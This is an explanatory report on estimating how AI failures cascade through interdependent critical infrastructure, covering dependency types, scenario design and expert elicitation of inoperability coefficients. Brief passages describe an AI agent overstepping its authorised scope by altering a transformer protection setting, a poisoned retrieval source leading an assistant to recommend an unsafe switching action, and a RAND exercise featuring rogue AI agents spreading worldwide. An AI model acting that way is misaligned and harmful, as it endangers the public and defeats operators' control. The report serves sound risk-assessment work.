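# Estimating the impact of AI failures across interdependent critical infrastructure

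## Critical infrastructure, its dependencies and the ways AI can fail in it

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose disruption would seriously harm safety, the economy or essential services, such as power, water, telecommunications, transport, health care and finance. The US government counts 16 such sectors. In *SoK*, the Australian science agency CSIRO's review of AI security research, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) write that these systems tolerate very little failure, depend on one another in complicated ways and often run on old equipment that operators can seldom stop for testing.

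Many operators of critical infrastructure now use artificial intelligence (AI), and when an AI system fails in one sector, the harm can spread to others. For example, a bad forecast at an electricity company can leave a household without water. The total harm depends on which other services relied on the failed one and how long each takes to recover. Analysts developed most of their methods for estimating such harm with blackouts, storms and deliberate attacks in mind, and AI failures are a more recent addition to these causes.

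### Dependencies

A dependency is a link through which the state of one infrastructure affects the state of another. For example, water supply depends on power because water companies need electricity for their pumps. In an interdependency, each infrastructure affects the other. During California's 2001 power crisis, power cuts reduced natural gas production, which left gas-fired power stations with less fuel. Interdependencies matter because damage can spread back to the infrastructure where it started.

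The usual vocabulary comes from *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001). The paper defines two infrastructures as interdependent if the state of each influences or correlates with the state of the other. It divides the links between them into four types, which can overlap.

In a physical dependency, one infrastructure needs the material output of another. A Penn State World Campus course on health care systems reprints the original definitions, including the example of a railway and a coal-fired power station that each supply something the other needs to run. In a cyber dependency, one infrastructure needs information from another. Power grids need data from the computers that monitor and control them remotely, and a shop's card reader is useless when the data line is down. A geographic dependency comes from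 being in the same place. If a power line and a fibre-optic cable hang under one bridge, damage to the bridge can cut both and close the road. A logical dependency is any other kind, and it usually arises from human decisions. Low petrol prices, for example, link the oil industry to road traffic because more people drive on holiday and the roads become congested.

The geographic type fits poorly with the others because, as the authors acknowledge, neither infrastructure in the bridge case influences the other. The case meets their definition only through the clause about correlation. An analyst who models the bridge as an ordinary dependency will wrongly predict that a fault in the telephone cable brings down the power line. It is safer to treat damage to the bridge as a single event that affects several infrastructures at once.

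In *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, Petit and Lewis (2016) complain that logical dependencies have become a catch-all for "human factors" and are rarely included in assessments. For AI, this omission could be serious. Suppose that a power company's AI scheduling tool fails badly, and a water company switches off its own similar tool as a precaution. The water company is now working by hand because of a failure in the power sector, even though no goods or data passed between the two companies and they may be hundreds of miles apart.

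Reliance on an AI system is mostly a cyber dependency because the system supplies information, such as a forecast or a ranking of alarms. But the data centre that runs the model needs electricity, so a grid operator that uses the model may have created a circular dependency without noticing.

Dependencies also change with circumstances. A hospital does not need diesel deliveries on an ordinary day, but after a storm brings down the power lines, it needs fuel for its generator, a tanker and driver to deliver it, and a clear road. Similarly, a utility that loses its AI system comes to depend on things it hardly used before, chiefly staff who remember how to run the service without it.

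### Cascading, common-cause and escalating failures

A cascade is a failure in one infrastructure that causes failures in others that depend on it. Engineers who study power grids use the word more narrowly, for a series of component failures within one grid. *Resilience to High Consequence Cascading Failures of Critical Infrastructure Networks* gives the example of Winter Storm Uri, which hit Texas in February 2021. The storm disrupted natural gas production, which disrupted gas-fired power stations and then the wider grid. The disruption then spread to water distribution and the state's petrochemical industry, and no single operator was responsible for the whole chain.

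In a common-cause failure, several infrastructures fail at once from one shared source, such as a flood, a faulty software update or an AI model used by companies in different sectors. In an escalating failure, one fault worsens a separate fault that it did not cause. For example, a telephone exchange breaks down on the same day that a landslide blocks the road, so the engineers arrive ten hours late and the outage lasts longer.

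Real events mix these patterns. Severe cold across a state can freeze gas wells, power stations and water mains separately, while failures also spread from one system to the next. An analyst who blames the power failure for all of the lost water service will overestimate water's dependence on power, and will repeat the error in every later estimate that uses that figure.

### Where operators use AI now

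Some of these uses are old. Programs have scanned security logs for anomalies since the 1990s, according to Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) in *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, the report of a June 2024 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. At the time, they found no explicit example of generative AI (the kind that produces text or code, such as ChatGPT) in operational technology, the equipment and software that monitors and controls physical processes.

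The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a broad guide, with eight partner agencies in the United States and six other countries. CISA sorts AI uses by their distance from the machinery, and mixes established uses with potential ones. It places mainly predictive models, which learn patterns from past data, close to the machinery. Some modern controllers run small predictive models to spot anomalies or balance loads. Supervisory systems use larger ones to catch early signs of equipment trouble and predict when a machine will need maintenance. Language models typically run further from the machinery, in the company's business network, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

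Electricity has the most detailed public accounts. Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, divides the grid operator's work into forecasting, scheduling and dispatch, the last of which means moving power to where people need it, and AI has a foothold in all of this:

- For forecasting and dispatch, ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes models that improve forecasts and give real-time recommendations to the people who run the Texas grid.
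- For scheduling, EPRI (2026), an electricity research institute, presented work on unit commitment, the problem of deciding in advance which power stations to switch on, along with a tool that automates planning studies.
- For operator assistance, both EPRI and Choi present tools that help control-room staff to handle alarms.
- For cyber defence, NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from a US national laboratory, lists anomaly detection, vulnerability assessment and incident response. Storm restoration is on the same list of uses.

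The use of language models in grid operations has advanced since the 2024 workshop, for example in California. The California Independent System Operator coordinates the grid for much of the western United States. Every day it receives more than 500 new requests to take generating equipment out of service and about 200 for transmission lines. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, described a pilot of a language-model tool for such requests. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro's account of a 2026 conference panel, reports that the tool is now in daily use. Each night, a group of AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves) analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes, before human reviewers start work and make the final decisions. Khuhro, an executive of the company that built the tool,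 reports its speed but not its error rate, which an estimate of impact would need.

Evidence of AI use is patchier outside electricity. Banks use AI to detect fraud. In the water sector, Crichton and colleagues found no current or near-term uses in operational technology or information technology, and they could not establish how many organisations in water, energy or finance were using AI. Those findings are two years old, so anyone writing a scenario about a water company would need to ask the company how it uses AI now.

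All these uses are either advisory or direct control, and the difference matters a good deal for impact. In advisory use, a person receives the AI system's output and decides what to do. In direct control, the output changes the physical process without human intervention, for example by opening a valve or slowing a generator. CISA urges operators to limit direct control without a human in the loop, and says language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions. Practice so far seems consistent with this advice. Verdantix's *Market Insight* finds that adoption is speeding up in forecasting and planning but remains limited in real-time autonomous control.

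Most AI failures in infrastructure today would cause physical harm only if a person failed to stop them. It is hard to say how much protection this gives. A reviewer who faces several hundred requests that a machine has already checked may not check them all again. An advisory forecast can also come close to direct control if the company's scheduling software reads it automatically, even if the operating manual still calls it advisory.

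### Three kinds of AI failure

An AI failure here means that an AI system malfunctions, becomes unavailable or acts outside its authorised scope, and that no attacker intended the damage. These three kinds of failure behave quite differently once they begin.

The first type of failure is wrong output, such as a demand forecast that is too low or a step in a safety procedure that a language model invented. CISA describes one common cause, model drift, in which the plant or its surroundings change, the incoming data no longer resemble the training data, and accuracy declines. False alarms also do harm, because they can shut down a working machine and distract staff from a faulty one. Wrong output may go unnoticed for days, so the analyst often cannot tell when the event began. An attacker can produce the same errors by corrupting the training data or the sensor readings, but in that case the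 attacker chooses the error for the damage it will do.

Loss of the AI service is usually much easier to notice. It can happen when the vendor's cloud platform or the connection to it goes down, and some industrial devices with built-in AI may need the internet to function. The consequences then depend on manual fallback, which means running the infrastructure by hand or with simpler automation. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can leave staff without the manual skills this requires. It also says that recovery can take longer when nobody can explain an AI system's decisions, because engineers struggle to diagnose the system. If an attacker caused the outage, the operator has a reason to delay restarting the system, because the attacker may disable it again as soon as it returns.

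Action outside authorised scope can occur only when an AI system is able to take actions itself. For example, an agent assigned to draft maintenance reports might change a protection setting on a transformer because it has access and the change seems to help with its task. Such problems can escalate before operators notice them. Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", which combines narrow permissions, human approval at set points and a way to undo the system's actions. An agent that exceeds its scope may look just like an intruder from the outside, even though no person directed it to cause the damage.

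One kind of AI failure can lead to another. An operator who discovers that a forecasting system has been wrong for a week will probably switch it off, and the company must then deal with the loss of the forecasting service as well as a week of bad decisions.

### Failure and attack

Crichton and colleagues distinguish failures and vulnerabilities in the AI that operators deploy from the malicious use of AI against infrastructure. In an AI-assisted attack, a person uses AI to cause damage deliberately, perhaps by mapping a company's network or finding a weakness in it. Attackers can also target the operator's AI system. Neither case is an AI failure as defined above, although the downstream consequences may be very similar.

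Attacks and accidental failures can unfold in similar ways, as an example from Thapa and colleagues shows. An electricity transmission company uses an AI assistant that retrieves information from engineering manuals and past incident tickets. An intruder tampers with one of those sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe. The operator, tired and short of time, accepts it. Stress builds up on neighbouring systems, and other tools that draw on the same bad information delay containment. If there were no intruder and the manual were simply out of date, events from the operator's decision onwards could be identical.

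An analyst can therefore use the same dependencies to model attacks and AI failures, but needs separate probabilities, because attackers choose their targets and can wait for a bad moment. The errors of an AI model that has drifted aren't deliberate, but they may still cluster at bad moments, because a model tends to do worst in conditions that its training data lacked. For a power grid, those could include the extreme weather that leaves the least spare capacity. Recovery also differs, because after an attack engineers have to make sure that the intruder has gone before they trust the system again.

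### What an estimate has to supply

CISA uses the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition of risk, which combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. For infrastructure, it helps to split the consequences into how far the event spreads and how long it lasts, which, with probability, gives three quantities to estimate. Spread and duration should be estimated separately because they depend on different factors. A six-hour blackout hardly affects a hospital with two days of generator fuel, but the same hospital is in serious trouble on the third day of a long one.

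Analysts begin an estimate with a written scenario that fixes which AI system fails, in which sector and how badly. They measure severity as inoperability, the share of a sector's normal output that is lost, from 0 (working as planned) to 1 (fully stopped). Next they ask people who run the services how much of one sector's inoperability would pass to another, and they test those people on questions with known answers to see how far to trust their judgment. They put the resulting figures into a model that calculates how inoperability spreads from sector to sector, with each sector's recovery time setting how quickly its inoperability shrinks. They then add up the lost service over the whole period and put a value on it to get the loss if the scenario happens. The probability that it happens is a separate input, and for AI it is likely to be the weakest one, because few AI incidents in infrastructure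 have been recorded. Analysts therefore use blackouts and software outages as evidence where these seem similar enough, and otherwise rely on expert judgment.

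## Writing the failure scenario

"A faulty AI update disrupts the power grid" is too vague to serve as a scenario. It could mean fifteen minutes of odd electricity prices or a week without power across a whole country. If an analyst asks two water company managers how much pumping would stop, each has to invent most of the event before answering, and they will invent different events. Their answers could differ tenfold even if they agree about how water supply depends on power.

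### What a scenario has to fix

The analyst can avoid this by fixing seven things in advance. The table does so for one faulty update, with figures invented for illustration.

| What to fix | The faulty update |
|---|---|
| Initiating fault | After an update, an AI forecasting tool keeps using last week's mild temperatures. It forecasts an evening peak of 7,500 megawatts (MW), but actual demand will be 10,000 MW. |
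| Systems reached | One regional grid operator, whose scheduling software reads the forecast automatically. No neighbouring operator uses the tool. |
| Season and load | A freezing weekday in January, in a region where most homes have electric heating. |
| Working safeguards | 500 MW of reserves and imports, and automatic protection against a total collapse of the grid. Staff no longer check the older forecasting program. |
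| Time to detection | Staff notice the error at 3 p.m., three hours before the peak and too late to start the slower power stations. |
| Initial loss of service | At 6 p.m. the operator disconnects 2,000 MW of demand, an inoperability of 0.2 in the power sector. |
| End point | Every affected sector is back to within 1% of its normal output. |

The initial loss follows from the other entries. The region needs 10,000 MW, and the operator has scheduled 7,500 MW and can find another 500 MW, so it must cut 2,000 MW of demand.

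Small changes to the table would produce a very different event. On a mild night in April, last week's temperatures would be nearly right and plenty of power stations would be idle, so the same bug might cost the operator some money without cutting off anyone's electricity. If staff noticed the error at dawn, they would have time to start more power stations. If the neighbouring operators had installed the same update, they would be short of power too and the imports would disappear, which would make this a common-cause failure.

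The initial loss should cover only the sector where the failure starts. If a power failure stops water pumps, an analyst who includes the pumps in the initial loss will count them twice, because the model also calculates the effect of the power failure on the water sector.

The end point is easy to forget. After an evening like this one, the operator would probably withdraw the forecasting tool for weeks, and its staff would schedule power stations more cautiously and at greater expense. The end point in the table excludes those weeks because customers have their electricity back by then. An analyst working for the operator's insurer might well want to include them.

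### Forward from a fault

Most engineers would build a scenario by choosing a fault and asking what happens next. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an industry analyst interviewed in Network World's *AI will likely shut down critical infrastructure on its own* (2026), wants operators to do this for every AI component that can influence a physical process. They would ask what happens if the system misreads demand, how it responds when sensor readings shift gradually, and what would stop it from running out of control. The people who run the equipment can check each step of such a scenario, but they can only start from faults they think of.

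In 2024, Daniel Gerstein and Emily Leidy of RAND, a US research organisation, applied a method for assessing emerging technologies to AI in critical infrastructure for the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). According to NISO's *Artificial Intelligence and Critical Infrastructure (Rand Analysis)*, a summary of their report, they first judged how available the relevant AI would become over ten years. They considered the maturity of the science, demand and market forces, resources, legal and ethical obstacles, and how easily people could obtain the technology. They then wrote scenarios that each combined a threat, a vulnerability and a consequence. RAND describes the underlying evidence as literature on smart cities.

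With this method, the analyst asks whether anyone will be using the technology before imagining how it fails, but the scenarios are only as good as the technology forecast. Gerstein and Leidy thought AI would very likely still be "narrow" (confined to particular tasks) at the end of the ten years. Two years after that forecast, California's grid operator already uses AI agents every night. Scenarios that assume narrow AI may be of little help with agents that exceed their authorised scope. The method also covers adversaries who use AI against infrastructure, cases that an analyst of AI failures would have to separate out.

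### Backward from a level of damage

An analyst can also choose a level of damage and ask which failures could cause it. This requires a threshold. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes some for loss of control, which broadly means that people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. It draws on a 2011 DHS risk assessment, which counted a flood, a hurricane or a cyberattack on physical infrastructure as nationally important if it caused more than $100 million in direct economic losses. For a cyberattack on data, the threshold was $1 billion.

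Stix and colleagues adopted the $1 billion figure and adjusted it for inflation to about $1.4 billion. They call a loss of control that costs less than this a "deviation". A "bounded" loss of control exceeds the threshold, but people can still contain it, though perhaps at great cost. They reserve "strict" loss of control for human extinction.

The invented outage shows how to work backward from these figures. Suppose that each megawatt-hour of undelivered electricity costs society $10,000, another invented number. Disconnecting 2,000 MW then costs $20 million an hour, and the outage would have to last 70 hours to reach $1.4 billion. A bad forecast alone could hardly cause an outage that long, because demand falls overnight and the operator can start more power stations by morning. The analyst has to find something that would keep the power off for about three days, such as damaged transformers.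 To reach $100 million, the outage would need to last only five hours, and a bad forecast on a cold evening might be enough to cause that.

The threshold therefore determines which failures receive attention. The lower threshold seems more suitable for infrastructure, because an AI failure that cuts off electricity is more like an attack on physical equipment than an attack on data.

Stix and colleagues also separate severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) from persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). This is close to the distinction between spread and duration. But the published scenarios they plotted rarely contained enough detail about persistence, so they used the same economic estimate for both scales. As a result, their chart cannot distinguish a short national blackout from a long local one that costs the same.

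### By exercise

In an exercise, the organisers write the opening of the scenario and the participants supply much of the rest through their decisions. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) reported in *Infinite Potential* on four runs of a RAND exercise held over two months from spring 2025. They chose this format because they think games suit problems whose important factors nobody yet understands well.

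Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The scenario opened 12 to 18 months in the future, after a massive cyberattack had hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power companies, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide. The agents had no known motive, so the event was closer to an AI failure than to the attack it had first appeared to be.

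The four groups had 50 members in total, with 11 to 14 in each. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

Participants' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed. They saw an attack by China as an act of war that called for a forceful response, but if rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. The United States could hardly do both. Every group wanted to shut down the riskiest machines and leave the others running, but participants doubted the government could. They were also unsure which infrastructure most needed protection, and fell back on DHS's standard list of sectors.

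That last finding may partly reflect who took part. Smith and colleagues list officials and analysts but no category for people who run power stations or waterworks, who might have known. The organisers also made small changes to the scenario between runs, so differences between the groups do not come only from the participants. The exercise did not produce a probability or an estimate of losses, and RAND did not design it to.

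### The reasonable worst case

Analysts have to decide how bad to make any scenario, and this choice matters most to a government that wants to compare floods, pandemics and cyberattacks. The UK uses the "reasonable worst-case scenario", which the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* defines as the worst plausible form of a risk, after assessors have discarded highly unlikely variations. A government document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) adds that the scenario must be "challenging yet plausible" and rest on evidence such as intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent. Using the same standard for every risk prevents officials from comparing the best case of one with the worst case of another.

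Officials then score the scenario. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which uses a similar method to the national register, scores each scenario from 1 to 5 for its likelihood over the next five years and from 1 to 5 for its impact. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments*, likelihood in the national register means the percentage chance that the scenario will occur at least once in the assessment period, and impact covers seven broad categories.

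Scores depend a good deal on how officials define the scenario. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, compared two entries in an earlier edition of the register. Officials rated the impact of cyberattacks on infrastructure, taken together, as "moderate". They gave a "catastrophic" rating to a separate scenario in which an attack brings down the whole national electricity transmission system and everyone without a backup generator loses power without warning. Professional Security reported that this scenario included secondary effects on mobile and internet services, so officials had built a cascade into it.

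A reasonable worst case is harder to write for an AI failure than for a flood, because AI failures have so little precedent. Officials can use long flood records to decide which variations are too unlikely to keep, but for a faulty AI model they have to rely mostly on judgment. A cautious official and a bold one could therefore arrive at very different scenarios.

The method also leaves out milder events, which may account for more of the expected loss. Suppose an AI failure has a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion loss in a given year and a 20% chance of causing a $1 billion loss. The expected annual loss is $100 million from the severe event and $200 million from the milder one. An analyst who needs the total expected loss would have to write several scenarios of different severity.

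### What scenarios reveal and what they distort

Scenarios are good at exposing links that people have overlooked. In the second half of the RAND exercise, all four groups recommended responses that required large-scale coordination with companies and foreign governments. Only one of these well-informed groups pointed out that the rogue agents had probably compromised the telecommunications network this coordination would need. A table of dependencies between sectors could easily omit the emergency response's dependence on telecoms too, since it appears only once a crisis has begun.

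Scenarios are much less reliable as a guide to probability. People tend to find an event more likely when they can picture it, so adding detail to a story can make it seem more likely even as it makes the story less probable. The chance that A and B both happen is the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B given A, so it can never exceed the chance of A alone. Rating the combination as more likely than A alone is a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

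In the faulty update example, suppose that such a bug has a 10% chance of appearing in a given year, that one bug in ten coincides with a severe cold spell, that staff don't notice half of those until the afternoon, and that reserves then fall short one time in five. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or one in a thousand. A reader may well find the full story more convincing than the statement that a forecasting tool will have a bug this year, even though the bug alone is a hundred times more likely.

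The analyst can calculate consequences from the detailed story and estimate the probability of a broader class of events, such as any AI failure that cuts off a fifth of a region's power for at least an hour. But other events in that class may cause much larger or smaller losses than the one in the story.

A set of scenarios can also mislead, because its authors chose what to include. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios involving loss of control, of which only 12 were concrete enough for their costs to be estimated. Two of the 12 concerned the disruption of critical infrastructure and four concerned human extinction. The researchers acknowledge that extinction may be overrepresented because its cost is comparatively simple to estimate. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios would cost about $30 billion, more than 20 times their threshold for a national event. A six-hour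 version of the invented outage would cost $120 million, far less than any of them. Anyone who treated these scenarios as a sample of likely AI failures would miss the kind of event that operators are most likely to face.

### Gartner's prediction

The best-known recent claim about AI failures in infrastructure is a forecast by the business research firm Gartner. Its press release of 12 February 2026, *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country*, predicts that the shutdown will happen by 2028 and that the AI will be part of a cyber-physical system, in which computers control machinery. Gartner gives the example of a predictive model that misclassifies ordinary demand as instability and triggers unnecessary power cuts across whole regions or countries.

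Gartner's prediction gives an initiating fault and a rough idea of the result, but as a scenario it omits the season, the safeguards, the time to detection and the end point. As a forecast, it has no stated probability, method or count of past events. Gartner also does not define "shut down", which might include a twenty-minute power cut in one city or only a national blackout. Across the G20 group of large economies, the smaller event could be quite likely, but a national blackout would be extraordinary.

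Gartner refers its clients to a longer report from December 2025 by its analysts Katell Thielemann and Wam Voster. The extracts in Cyolo's *Gartner® Predicts 2026*, a security vendor's page promoting that report, do not explain how Gartner derived its prediction. In them, the analysts write that misconfigured AI "can lead to catastrophic failures", a much weaker claim than that it will. Express Computer, a trade publication, also softened the prediction, reporting that such a system "could" shut down infrastructure. The experts whom Network World interviewed were alarmed, and one called the risks extremely likely, but none offered a number. In its standard disclaimer, Gartner (2026) describes its publications as opinions that readers should not take as statements of fact.

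Gartner's prediction is best treated as one firm's opinion and should not be used as the probability in an estimate. Gartner could have made it testable by writing, for example, that before the end of 2028 a configuration error in an AI system, with no attacker involved, will cut off at least a million customers in a G20 country for at least an hour. Forecasters could then estimate the probability of that event, and anyone could check whether it happened.

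Defenders of scenarios would reply that scenarios are for planning. The Cabinet Office says its reasonable worst cases are not predictions and exist to prepare the country for a broad range of risks. Smith and colleagues likewise wanted to learn which plans and capabilities the government lacked. Their participants looked for "no-regret" measures, such as stronger cyberdefences around critical infrastructure, that would help no matter who had caused the attack. Gartner's advice, which includes a secure override that lets authorised staff take control from the AI, may be sensible even if its prediction is wrong.

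This is a good defence of the RAND exercise, which made no forecast. It works less well for Gartner, which called its claim a prediction and gave it a date. It is also incomplete for anyone with a limited budget. A utility can add a cheap override without knowing how often it will need one, but a government choosing between backup generators for waterworks and a second forecasting system for the grid has to know roughly how likely each failure is and how much harm it would do. US agencies had to assess AI risks to each infrastructure sector, but *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report from the GAO, Congress's audit office, found that DHS's guidance did not have them fully measure either likelihood or harm.

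## Asking operators how one outage affects another

After defining a scenario, the analyst assigns each link between sectors a dependency coefficient, the fraction of one sector's inoperability that passes directly to another. If a complete loss of power would directly cut water supply by 40%, water's coefficient for power is 0.4.

Many analysts take these numbers from national accounts, which record what each industry buys from every other. The data are thorough and easy to obtain, but spending is a poor measure of dependence. A hospital, for example, spends little on water but can't run for long without it. Sellevåg (2021) adds in *Exploring Dynamic Inoperability Input-Output Modelling of Cascading Consequences in a Total Defence*, a report from Norway's defence research institute, that a large disruption can change how industries trade with each other. Analysts who rely on economic data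 therefore often limit the initial shock to 10%, which rules out modelling a major blackout. Sellevåg recommends asking experts in each sector instead. Analysts studying AI failures have little choice but to do this, because they can infer almost nothing about the effects of a forecasting tool's failure from its price.

### Choosing the experts and giving them one scenario

Prezelj and Žiberna (2013), in *Consequence-, time- and interdependency-based risk assessment in the field of critical infrastructure*, describe a Slovenian elicitation in enough detail for others to copy. They divided the country's infrastructure into 17 subsectors, such as electricity, drinking water and road transport. With help from government ministries, they invited the organisations that manage, control or regulate the main infrastructure in each. About 200 people discussed the draft questionnaire at a joint meeting,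 and 121 experts and managers then attended 17 workshops, one per subsector. Participants received the questions and definitions in advance, gave their own answers at the workshop, then debated for two or three hours until everyone accepted a single set of figures.

Many of the experts could judge only their own part of a subsector, so the researchers had to combine partial answers. Most elicitations will have this problem, because a manager may know a city's waterworks well but not know how a rural supplier copes. For an AI failure, the group also needs somebody who knows what the system does day to day. At a water company, that is more likely to be a control-room supervisor than the executive who bought the software.

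The experts in every Slovenian workshop considered the same event, in which a subsector breaks down completely, for no stated reason, and nobody takes countermeasures. Prezelj and Žiberna concede that this is somewhat artificial, but argue that it spares experts from having to think through dozens of possible causes and backups and makes their answers comparable across subsectors.

The assumption of no countermeasures would work badly for AI because manual fallback is the main countermeasure when an AI system fails. A water company told to ignore it might report a huge loss from the failure of a scheduling tool that staff could replace with a spreadsheet. It is better to ask what would happen with the staff and equipment the company has today. The analyst has to tell every sector to use the same assumption, or one will count its generators while another leaves them out.

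### Asking each sector about its own needs

The Slovenian experts rated how far their own subsector depended on each of the others, so the electricity experts did not have to estimate what a blackout would do to hospitals. Sellevåg recommends the same approach, because operators know what an outage does to their own service but often find it hard to estimate the effects further downstream.

The operator that depends on a service knows more about the effects of losing it than the operator that supplies it. A water company has been through power cuts and knows how many of its pumps have generators, how much water its tanks hold and which valves staff can turn by hand. The power company knows how much electricity the waterworks uses, but it can't tell from the meter whether the tanks would last two days or only a few hours in a power cut.

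Suppliers do know some things that their customers don't. A grid operator knows which districts it would disconnect first, and a telecoms company knows whether a customer's main line and backup line run through the same trench. An analyst can collect the coefficients from customers and then ask suppliers to look for mistakes that customers made because they lacked this information.

AI makes the customer's view less complete than usual. A water company can describe its own forecasting tool, but it probably can't tell whether its power, telecoms and chemical suppliers all use the same AI model. If they do and that model fails, the company could lose several suppliers at once. The company could describe each dependency accurately without revealing the risk of this common-cause failure.

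### Leaving out indirect effects

The experts should report direct effects only, because the model calculates the indirect ones. A small example with invented figures shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose that during an outage of 6 to 12 hours:

- a complete loss of power directly stops 40% of water supply, because pumps stop
- a complete loss of power directly stops 50% of telecoms
- a complete loss of telecoms directly stops 10% of water supply, because staff can't control remote pumps.

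In a blackout, water supply falls by 45%. The power loss causes 40% directly, and another 5% comes from losing half of telecoms as well (0.5 × 0.1). A water manager who remembers a real blackout may well give 45% as the answer. The model will then add the 5% again and arrive at 50%.

The most experienced people are especially likely to make this error, because the blackouts they remember took out the phones too. So the analyst has to describe a situation nobody has seen: "Suppose the power fails, but your phones and data links keep working."

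### The Italian interviews: turning words into coefficients

Few managers can say whether a coefficient is 0.03 or 0.05. They can usually say whether their service would carry on, struggle or stop. Setola, De Porcellinis and Sforna (2009), in *Critical infrastructure dependency assessment using the input–output inoperability model*, built a method around this. They interviewed experts on Italian infrastructure about technical and operational matters, and converted the answers into coefficients for the inoperability model, which calculates how failures spread. Sellevåg's adaptation of their scale has ten levels:

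| Verbal level | Effect on the expert's own infrastructure | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0 |
| Negligible, very limited, limited | Local consequences that do not directly affect its ability to operate | 0.005, 0.008, 0.010 |
| Some, modest, significant degradation | Poorer service in one region | 0.020, 0.030, 0.050 |
| Provides only some services | Only some essential services in one region | 0.100 |
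| Nearly stops | Only some essential services nationwide | 0.300 |
| Complete stop | No services | 0.500 |

The steps between ratings are very uneven. An expert who chooses "limited" instead of "negligible" changes the coefficient by 0.005, but choosing "nearly stops" instead of "provides only some services" triples it.

The top value is also odd, because the scale gives 0.5 when one sector's complete failure stops another completely. All of the inoperability has passed across, so the coefficient should be 1. The values are best read as scores for comparing dependencies across a whole country. A loss estimate needs the actual share of output lost, so an analyst making one should ask for percentages. Prezelj and Žiberna came closer to this with five categories, from "nonexistent" (0–1%) through "medium" (34–66%) to "complete" (99–100%), although the percentages were only a guide.

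Setola and colleagues summarise the coefficients with two averages for each sector. A sector's dependency index is the average of the coefficients for how other sectors' failures affect it, and measures how fragile it is. Its influence gain is the average of the coefficients for how its own failure affects the other sectors, and measures how much harm it can pass on.

Sellevåg applied both to a fictitious case that added defence, health care and food to the Italian one. For an outage of 6 to 12 hours, air transport was the most fragile sector, and electricity, electronic communications and satellite services had the most influence. But about three-quarters of the satellites' influence comes from one coefficient, the 0.3 for air transport's dependence on satellites. If that entry had been one level lower, their influence would have halved. Before anyone spends money based on such a ranking,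 it is worth finding the single answers that most affect it and checking them with the experts who gave them.

Even careful analysts can make mistakes with a scale like this. Sellevåg's text gives health care's coefficient for electricity as 0.02, meaning some degradation, but the matrix lists 0.008, meaning a barely noticeable effect on hospitals.

### Asking about several durations

A coefficient only makes sense for a stated length of outage. In the invented example, the water company loses 40% of its supply when the power is off for 6 to 12 hours. It might lose nothing in the first two hours, while its tanks are full, and 90% on the second day, when its generators run out of fuel.

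In *Time‐Varying Input‐Output Inoperability Model*, Conte (2013) replaces the fixed coefficient with one that changes with the severity and duration of the outage. Conte draws on operators' experience in Italy to capture the effect of different backups, and expects sectors to depend on one another more as an outage goes on. Sellevåg proposes a more modest solution, with a separate set of coefficients for each of seven periods: less than 2 hours, 2–6 hours, 6–12 hours, 12–24 hours, 1–3 days, 3–7 days and more than a week.

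Seven periods may be more than experts can manage. Prezelj and Žiberna wanted exact times for how soon the failure of each subsector would cause a crisis in society. Their experts couldn't give any, so they settled for four windows: up to 12 hours, 12–48 hours, 2 days to a week, and longer. The experts could use these, and gave sensible reasons for their choices. They put gas in the first window because Slovenia had no reserves beyond what was in the pipelines. They thought a failure of food distribution would take longer to cause a crisis because shops and homes hold stocks, and a failure of air transport would take more than a week.

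The number of questions also grows quickly. With 13 sectors, as in Sellevåg's case, each expert group has 12 dependencies to rate, or 84 ratings across seven periods. An analyst could ask fewer questions by asking when a dependency changes instead of rating it for every period. For example, a single answer to "When does your generator run out?" gives the time at which the coefficient jumps.

The loss of an AI service may not follow the usual pattern, in which dependence grows as the outage continues. The first day could be the worst, while staff look for old procedures. By the fourth day they may be quite good at working by hand, or they may be exhausted, so the analyst should ask about the first shift and the tenth separately.

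### Recording confidence with fuzzy numbers

Two experts may both choose "significant degradation", one based on 20 years of handling outages and the other as a guess. An earlier version of the Italian work, *A Methodology to Estimate Input-output Inoperability Model Parameters* (Setola, 2008), recorded the impact along with how long the failure lasted, how confident the expert was and how reliable the expert seemed. The 2009 study used fuzzy numbers to carry the expert's confidence into the model.

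A fuzzy number covers a range of values instead of a single one, and gives each value a degree of membership between 0 and 1, which measures how well it fits what the expert meant. The simplest kind is triangular and needs three figures: the lowest value that could fit, the best fit and the highest that could fit. If a water expert's answer becomes the triangle (0.03, 0.05, 0.10), then 0.05 has a membership of 1, and anything below 0.03 or above 0.10 has a membership of 0. Membership rises in a straight line from 0.03 to 0.05 and falls in a straight line from 0.05 to 0.10, so 0.04 has a membership of (0.04 − 0.03) ÷ (0.05 − 0.03), or 0.5. A less confident expert would get a wider triangle, perhaps (0.01, 0.05, 0.30).

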